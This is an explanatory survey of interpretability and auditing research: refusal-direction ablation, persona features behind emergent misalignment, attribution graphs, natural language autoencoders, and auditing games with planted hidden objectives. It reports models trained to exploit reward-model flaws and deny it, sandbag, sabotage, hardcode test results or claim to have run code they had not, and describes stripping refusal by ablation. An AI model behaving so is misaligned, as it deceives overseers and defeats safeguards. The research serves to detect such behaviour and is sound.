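Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average $(5, 2)$ on harmful requests and $(1, -1)$ on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, $r = (4, 3)$. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\hat{r} = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the projection $\hat{r} \cdot h$ measures how far an activation vector $h$ extends along this direction. A new harmful request produces $(6, 2)$ and a new harmless one produces $(1, 0)$.

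| Operation | Activation before | Activation after | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read (probing) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | 6 |
| Remove (ablation) | (6, 2) | (1.2, −1.6) | 0 |
| Add (steering) | (1, 0) | (5, 3) | 5.8 |
| Replace with the value from the harmless request (patching) | (6, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.8 |

Ablation removes the activation $h$'s projection onto a unit direction $\hat{r}$, leaving $h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$, to test whether the behaviour depends on that direction. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. Patching copies an activation from one input into the model's run on another, so it doesn't require a known direction.

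Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested it on 100 of each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent, and adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 100 per cent.

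Those effects are very large, but they were measured by counting phrases, so a model that produced gibberish would also score as not refusing. Removing almost any direction might also damage the model enough to stop it refusing. This is unlikely, because when Du and colleagues removed a refusal direction that they had computed from the base model, Instruct still refused 95 per cent of harmful requests.

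### What post-training keeps and what it changes

That comparison was part of a larger study of how post-training changes a model's internals. Du and colleagues examined factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence, mainly in the Llama and Mistral families.

To study knowledge, the researchers used patching. The model read a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and had to label it TRUE or FALSE. The researchers then replaced one activation at a time with its value from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded how far the answer moved towards TRUE. This gave a map of the layers and tokens that hold the relevant information. On seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama's base and Instruct versions had correlations of 0.98 or more. These correlations are slightly inflated, because the researchers first set the lower half of each map's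 range to zero, and two maps with many zeros tend to agree.

Patching activations from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old way of representing facts and added new ways.

The truthfulness direction also carried over from the base model to Instruct. Du and colleagues computed it by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and always tested it on a kind of statement they had not used to compute it. As a probe of Instruct's activations, the base model's direction did better than Instruct's own on three of six datasets and worse on the other three, with no gap above four percentage points. It also steered Instruct just as well, scoring 0.66 to 0.90 compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for Instruct's own direction, on a scale where 1 means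 a complete switch between TRUE and FALSE. These tests used only short statements with a fixed answer format, so they don't show that a direction from the base model would make an assistant more honest in conversation.

The results for refusal were different. The table shows how often Instruct refused after each intervention. "SFT" is a model that other researchers trained from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning.

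| Direction used on Instruct | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct's own | 1% | 100% |
| SFT's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction is nearly useless on Instruct. Adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, but removing it changed nothing. Removing even the SFT model's own direction only reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 99 to 79 per cent. Instruct, where one direction controls almost all of its refusal behaviour, is therefore not typical of every model. Transfer from a chat model to its base model works better, and the paper cites earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction also steered its base model.

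Du and colleagues last examined confidence, because post-trained models often give their chosen token a different probability than their base models do. They tested one suspected cause, a group of "entropy neurons" in the final layers. These neurons have large weights but barely affect the ranking of the tokens, so they act much like the temperature setting. The researchers identified ten in each model and found that the base and post-trained versions largely shared them, with very similar weights. They concluded that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on refusal, because a neuron can become more or less active even if its weights stay the same. Switching the neurons off in both models would be a more direct test.

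### Why narrow bad training spreads

Du and colleagues knew which behaviours they wanted to find, but sometimes researchers can see that a model has changed and don't know which concept to look for. Betley and colleagues found such a case when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

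*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in models without safety training and in reasoning models trained only by rewarding wrong answers, without examples of them.

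The team looked for the cause in four steps.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining. Then they recorded each feature's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after the fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength. For the features that produced the most misalignment, they then adjusted the strength one by one to keep incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less, and selected the ten with the strongest effect. They also subtracted these ten from the misaligned models to see whether the models recovered.
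4. Only then did they work out what the ten features stood for, by reading the texts on which each was most active.

The strongest feature was the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) that tell the model to play a role. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

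Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character in pretraining. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes those answers more likely. The model also picks up the character's other habits. As evidence, they note that some of the misaligned reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

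The suppression result is better evidence than the villainous answers. The team chose the ten features from 1,000 candidates because they had the strongest effects on the original GPT-4o, so those effects will look somewhat stronger than they are. Suppressing the features in the fine-tuned models was a more independent test. It shows that they help to sustain the misalignment, but not that they account for all of it. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviour found in any fine-tuned model. For example, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did lead to more factual errors.

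Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open-weight models. They also found features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with single features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and lowered the misalignment rates of misaligned models nearly to their original levels.

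Such a feature might also serve as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5 per cent bad examples, while misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. However, they already knew which feature to watch. They acknowledge that the audit was relatively easy because they had a behaviour that was easy to provoke, a set of questions that provoked it, and a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. As a partial check, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

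### Tracing a chain of steps

Steering with one feature shows that the feature affects the output, but not how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, a method they describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

Lindsey and colleagues first build a stand-in for the model that is easier to read. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to reproduce what the transformer's MLPs do. MLPs are the components, separate from attention, that process the information at each token. For a given prompt, they copy the attention pattern from the real model and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They can then calculate how strongly each active feature influences every later feature and the final token. They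 draw this as a graph, with features as points and influences as arrows, then delete the weak parts and group similar features by hand.

One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which, together with "say a capital" features, led to "say Austin". A direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin.

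The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" stayed largely unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer on its own.

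The same method showed Haiku planning a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between them. When the researchers injected features for a different word at the line break in 25 poems, Haiku ended the second line with that word 70 per cent of the time. Intervening at any other token had no effect.

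The timing of an intervention matters in image generators too. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Stable Diffusion. They could predict the rough layout of the finished picture from the features active in each part of the image, even before the first step was complete. Changing features in the early steps altered the composition. In the middle steps it changed the style but not the composition, and in the last steps it changed only small details of texture. An experimenter who intervened only in the late steps might wrongly conclude that the features did not affect composition.

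Attribution graphs can also contradict a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The graph instead showed two parallel routes, one approximating the sum and the other finding its last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They say that even for those prompts, a graph covers only a small part of what the model does. The graph treats the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, and in one of their examples a key step happened through attention.

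Some of the tests are also weaker than they look, because the intervention technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and effects on features before that layer therefore agree with the graph automatically. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output, as with "Sacramento". They add that failing to find a problem with their method would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

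### Putting activations into words

People need training to read an attribution graph, and a sparse autoencoder can express only the concepts in its dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a single activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for a good reconstruction $\hat{h}$, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

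$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ scores 0. Because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, both models are first trained on Claude-generated summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

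Anthropic has used NLAs to investigate its own models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. Looking for a cause, the investigators found training prompts that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language.

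A description could give a useful lead by chance, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. In the rhyme about the carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and they edited it to mention a mouse. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they used the difference between the two to steer Opus. About half the time, Opus then ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

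That edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a note in the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without mentioning odd numbers. Steering with the resulting difference made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. But the set-up was fragile, and the even answers did not reappear when the researchers tried the prompt on Anthropic's public service.

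The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus suspected a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each conversation and checked whether any referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of conversations had such a reference, compared with 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. Opus never voiced a suspicion in seven of those ten evaluations. The rate of references rose when the researchers steered Opus towards the idea of being tested, and generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. These changes support using the rate for comparisons, but a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that Opus suspects a test 20 per cent of the time.

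Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information that the model has but fails to report. Qwen3-8B was better at naming an essay writer's native language when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay.

### Why a better score need not mean a better explanation

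NLA descriptions contain many false statements. The description for the carrot rhyme, for example, quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, especially those that recur over several tokens, and treating individual details with suspicion.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If a verbalizer wrote "dog" for every passage about cakes and "cake" for every passage about dogs, the reconstructor could learn the swap and the score would not drop.

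*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) trained on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. One was trained normally, and the other started from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The normal NLA scored 0.70 and the other scored 0.68, although a judge found 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims implausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims also fell during training, from 21 to 7.6 per cent, as its score improved.

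A few true details may still carry most of the information, while the rest of the text adds little. Both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 0.67. The experiment also used a small model and a fifth of the usual data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was right in 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of those about details, with a lower reconstruction score of 0.61.

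Larger comparisons also show that the reconstruction score can rise without the text becoming more truthful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models and combined unsupported claims and writing faults into one index. The index rose with the reconstruction score during training, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't show that one causes the other. The descriptions also became more informative over the same period, and a reader model could use them to tell closely related passages apart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs.

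Lek and colleagues judged each claim against the source text. This is a sensible way to check claims about the text, but it is less suitable for claims about the model, which can be correct without support in the text. For example, it may be true that the model plans to write "rabbit" even if the prompt never mentions a rabbit.

Tests of usefulness are a better guide, and they also show that longer training can hurt. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs. Every measure improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written. They think that training may replace details that help little in rebuilding the activation with details that help more. The descriptions also stopped improving early at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a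 wrong answer. To reduce false claims, they added a judge that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Using the judge briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but using it for a long time made them vague.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) offers a control that reverses one claim in a description and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. If it gets no worse, the reconstructor did not use the claim. If it gets worse, the reconstruction depended on the claim's wording, but the claim could still be false, as "dog" would be in the imaginary case above. To check an important claim, the researcher still has to intervene in the model itself.

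### Controls for plausible features

Sparse autoencoders face a similar difficulty, because people and language models are good at finding a theme in any list of texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as high on an automated interpretability rating as features from trained models. A random network still passes on patterns in its input, such as the identity of the current word, and an autoencoder can pick these up. A sensible control is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and count only the results that go beyond those from the copy.

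Interventions provide a stronger control. An untrained network doesn't refuse requests or plan rhymes, so a feature that changes these behaviours must involve something the model has learned. But a large enough intervention in any direction will change a model's output, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of an equally large intervention in a random direction. This comparison makes the odd-number experiment more convincing.

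Another criticism, made by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features, which limits their use as a stand-in for the model. They cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who compared dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30 per cent of the features matched.

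The remedy is to train several dictionaries and report how often a feature appears across them, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with their five crosscoders. Vetter and colleagues found similar persona features in four other models, which is stronger evidence than finding them again in a second dictionary. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still steer the model reliably, but the low overlap means that no single dictionary can be treated as a complete list of the model's concepts.

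Labels can also fail on new text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron could appear to represent one concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Lindsey and colleagues give a milder example from the Dallas prompt, where one of the features they grouped under "Texas" responds to law and government in Texas. The short label was good enough for that prompt but would mislead someone who relied on it for a legal question.

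Researchers usually check a feature's label by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in unseen text. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that a poor result is hard to interpret, because the fault may lie with the feature, the label or the checking procedure. Checking the label on a second kind of text helps. Wang and colleagues found that their sarcasm features were most active on sarcastic writing in web pages, and on instructions to play a sarcastic assistant in chat logs. Both results fit the label, which would be unlikely if it reflected only a quirk of one source.

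## Tests with a planted answer

Checks of this kind can support a particular finding, but they can't show what a method has missed, because nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's traits. Researchers make a model organism by giving a model a trait of their choice, so they know the right answer for at least that trait. They then hand the model to someone who doesn't know what the trait is and grade that person's findings.

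Researchers can plant a trait in a model by simply instructing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a method for ranking checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 by how strongly they favour whatever grades their work. Before using it, the researchers instructed a model to put one authority above all others (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership) and checked whether the method could identify which one. A method that failed this check would be useless on the real checkpoints, but passing is less conclusive because a blunt instruction may be much easier to detect than a preference acquired in training.

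### A hidden objective and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such a test run as a game. One group planted an objective in a model, and four teams who didn't know what it was tried to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models to get high scores, and to conceal this.

Planting the objective took three stages, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The first stage trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring film recommendations and needless decimal places. The second trained it to act on those biases. Marks and colleagues used imitation and reinforcement learning for this, while the replication used DPO on pairs of answers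 in which the preferred answer exploited more of the relevant biases. The last stage trained the model to deny its objective when questioned.

The replicators left five biases out of the second stage, and the model came to exploit those more often too. It had been trained on text about them, but no pair of answers had rewarded it for acting on them. This is reasonable evidence that the model had learned something more general than a list of separate habits.

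Sheshadri and colleagues' paper on AuditBench reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one successful technique was to inspect the active features of a sparse autoencoder. Marks and colleagues also reported two techniques that take the model out of its role as assistant. Samples revealed something about the biases 1.2 per cent of the time when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4 per cent of the time when it continued a third-person passage about "the assistant".

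Neither technique worked on the replication after its last stage of training, so a technique that works on one planted model may fail even on a close copy. The replicators did find a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding decimal places. But the feature also responded to chemistry, and they don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

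A method can also reveal a model's behaviours without revealing their cause. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an add-on that makes models describe what they have learned. With it attached, the replicated model (also used to test Diff Mining) reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, but never reported that it was trying to score well with reward models.

Four teams are too few to measure how good auditors are. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The same teams can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer.

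### Agents in place of people

A language model can play the same game many times with no memory of earlier runs. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may be higher than they would be on a new one.

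AuditBench, the benchmark on which researchers tested SVD rank truncation, has 56 games instead of one. It combines 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only when a particular subject comes up, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. To discourage confession, they used either supervised fine-tuning on answers that did not reveal the behaviour or KTO, which also trains on examples of answers to avoid.

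The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

Three of the tools changed how the agent got text from the model. The agent could have the model continue plain text without the chat format, have it write the user's side of the conversation, or supply the opening words of the model's answer. Each of these three tools also came in an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at once. Another tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that works through prepared scenarios.

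| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three sampling tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain-text continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, assisted | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words, assisted | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The average of 58.0 per cent combines very different results for models trained on documents and models trained on demonstrations. Assisted plain-text continuation succeeded 86.6 or 82.6 per cent of the time on the document-trained models, depending on how they had been trained not to confess. The overall average therefore implies a success rate of about 31 per cent on the demonstration-trained models. The tool presumably works so well on the document-trained models because they learned their behaviour from plain text.

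The five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four points. On the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent do worse.

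Introspection adapters later reached 59 per cent on the same benchmark. They extend Diff Interpretation Tuning to larger models and a much wider range of training examples, drawn from about 600 models with known traits. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but the adapters lead the 58.0 per cent in the table by only about one point.

### When good evidence doesn't help

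Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without having the agent investigate, by asking a language model to judge whether the tool's output contained strong evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test didn't always help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. In other runs, the tool misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. In runs where the agent read the Petri summaries, it sent the model about a third as many prompts of its own, and in half of those runs it used these prompts to follow up ideas from the summaries.

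The agent could also have the right evidence and miss what it meant. One model hardcoded the expected test results when it couldn't solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. These were close to the answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. It is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to think of the behaviour.

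Autoencoder features did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the trait in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in eight using the features. Two of the assisted sampling tools did better, with 15 successes each.

A tool for inspecting a model's internals may also appear to help when asking the model would have worked just as well. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used 720 models designed to separate what the tool adds from what an agent could learn by asking. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about the case, following a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. A third of the models had learned to explain their rule correctly, a third had no training in explanation, and the rest confidently gave a false rule based on other facts. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the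 model's answers in new cases.

When the explanations were true, reading them worked as well as using any internal tool. When they were absent or false, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the rule used them. The setting was favourable, with short rules and labelled facts, so the weak results give reason to doubt how well these tools would work in harder audits.

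### What a 60 per cent success rate means

Suppose that ten models in a hundred have a dangerous trait, and that a method flags 60 per cent of the models that have it and 20 per cent of those that don't.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models with the trait | 6 | 4 |
| Ninety models without it | 18 | 72 |

Only six of the 24 alarms are correct, so a model that triggers one has a 25 per cent chance of having the trait. A model that doesn't has a chance of 4 in 76, or about 5 per cent. This is about half the original risk of 10 per cent, so passing the audit is useful evidence, but it is far from ruling out the trait.

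AuditBench measures how often an agent finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it reports one in a harmless model. All its models have a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, as it would for a harmless model. A success rate of 58 per cent means that at least one of the ten guesses was right 58 per cent of the time. If each successful list contained one right guess, fewer than 6 per cent of all guesses would be right.

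Repeating the audit may not help much either, because a method could reach a 60 per cent success rate by always finding some traits and never finding others. Repetition would then find nothing new. If every run instead had an independent 60 per cent chance of finding the trait, three runs would miss it only 6 per cent of the time. The AuditBench results partly fit the first case. With ordinary chat alone, the agent detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

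How well the success rate on planted traits predicts success on an unknown trait depends on how closely that trait resembles the planted ones. If the method in the example caught 60 per cent of planted traits but only 20 per cent of natural ones, the same as its false-alarm rate, its results would not indicate whether a model had a natural trait.

Shenoy and colleagues report a false-alarm rate for one trait, sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Their adapter described something like sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of responses from two models that other researchers had trained to do it, and in 15.8 per cent from comparable models that didn't. One such response about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, so a prior probability of 10 per cent would rise to about 19 per cent. That is weak evidence, but ten other methods had failed to identify these two models reliably.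 The adapter also describes nonexistent traits when a model has none of the kind it is meant to detect, and Shenoy and colleagues call its false-positive rate high.

A better test includes harmless models and doesn't tell the auditor which they are. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. The researcher used these to classify all five correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the other two.

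The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the others in individual conversations, but the average scores did not reveal it because all five models sometimes behaved erratically. The researcher found this sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. There were no false alarms, but with only two harmless models, this is weak evidence that the method rarely produces them. A method that wrongly flagged 77 per cent of harmless models would still flag neither of the two about one time in twenty. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they did.

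### Are planted traits realistic?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted trait may be unlike one that arises by accident. A short round of training may change only a small, easily read part of the model. The planted trait may also have stronger effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that such training masked the effects of ordinary chat tuning. An AuditBench model also has only one planted behaviour, which the agent knows is there, while an ordinary assistant has many quirks that nobody has listed.

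Szablewski and colleagues tested how much it matters how a trait is planted. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. Within each model family, they adjusted the training until the trait appeared about equally often, so that a stronger trait could not explain why some models were easier to read. The 61 models still differed greatly in how easy they were to read, and the ranking of the training methods changed between traits.

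Their most realistic method added the trait to the data for OLMo's original preference training, and it usually produced some of the least readable models. They tested these models with an activation oracle, which resembles a natural language autoencoder but answers questions about activations. The oracle led to the right trait 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 41.1 per cent across all the trained models. It did almost as badly, at 16.3 per cent, on models that had learned the trait from another model's answers. Success on an easily read model organism may therefore depend as much on how researchers made it as on the quality of the tool.

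One response is to train model organisms in more varied and more natural ways, but researchers disagree about how. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in unrelated data. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, this made the trait harder for the oracle to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to. In all six of their comparisons, adding it made the model's written reasoning less like the original model's. They prefer training with DPO and then averaging the weights with the base model's, which in one case kept the trait at full strength and restored much of the lost medical accuracy.

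A trait can be easier to find in a more realistic model. When Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the OLMo models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Among their own medical models, a planted racial bias was easier to detect in those that were more accurate on medical questions, but a gender bias was harder to detect in those that were better at conversation. These are only correlations, but they suggest that testing a tool on a damaged model organism can lead researchers to underestimate the tool as well as overestimate it.

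*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* proposes training the trait into a model in a way that it could plausibly arise in practice. For example, misalignment could be left to develop from reinforcement learning that rewards cheating. If the causes are similar, the internal representations may be too. This is reasonable to expect, but it still needs testing against natural cases.

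Another complaint is that a model which admits its trait when asked is too easy to audit, so researchers also train models to deny their traits. AuditBench shows that this makes the audit harder. It doesn't show that the result resembles natural concealment, because researchers planted the denial too, in a separate round of training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* gives some reason to doubt the resemblance. Its truncation method may work by separating the trait from the denial, which might be harder if the two had developed together.

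The most direct reply is to try a method on traits that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model with a hidden tendency needs only a small push to show it openly. They train the model on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters to change, and compare the result with training all of them:

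$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all}}$$

A high $R$ at a small $p$ suggests that the tendency was already there. The method distinguished five model organisms from their matched controls, which ordinary prompting could not do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen, but Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

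They then turned to two natural cases that other researchers had found. One is that Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress in long conversations, but comparable Qwen and OLMo models don't. When only 15 to 25 per cent of its parameters were trained, Gemma showed about as much distress as when all of them were, while the other two models fell well short. Gemma also needed fewer parameters to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence. Distress was therefore easier for Gemma to learn than these other behaviours, and easier than it was for the other models.

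The second case has only one of these controls. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. At 5 per cent of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. Safety training may have made Qwen especially slow to learn the other two behaviours, so the gap could appear even if Qwen had no hidden tendency to invent results.

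These are the best results so far for a method that works on both planted and natural traits. They don't yet show that it would find an unknown trait, because the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit. A fair comparison would include models with no known hidden trait and count how often each method reported one in them.

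## Training records as evidence, and the case against studying only finished models

An audit that finds a trait nobody planted, such as Gemma's apparent distress, doesn't explain how the model acquired it. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) think this gap is serious enough that the field should change what it studies. They argue that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that research on finished models describes one set of weights without explaining why training produced it. An account of the process would apply to every model it can produce.

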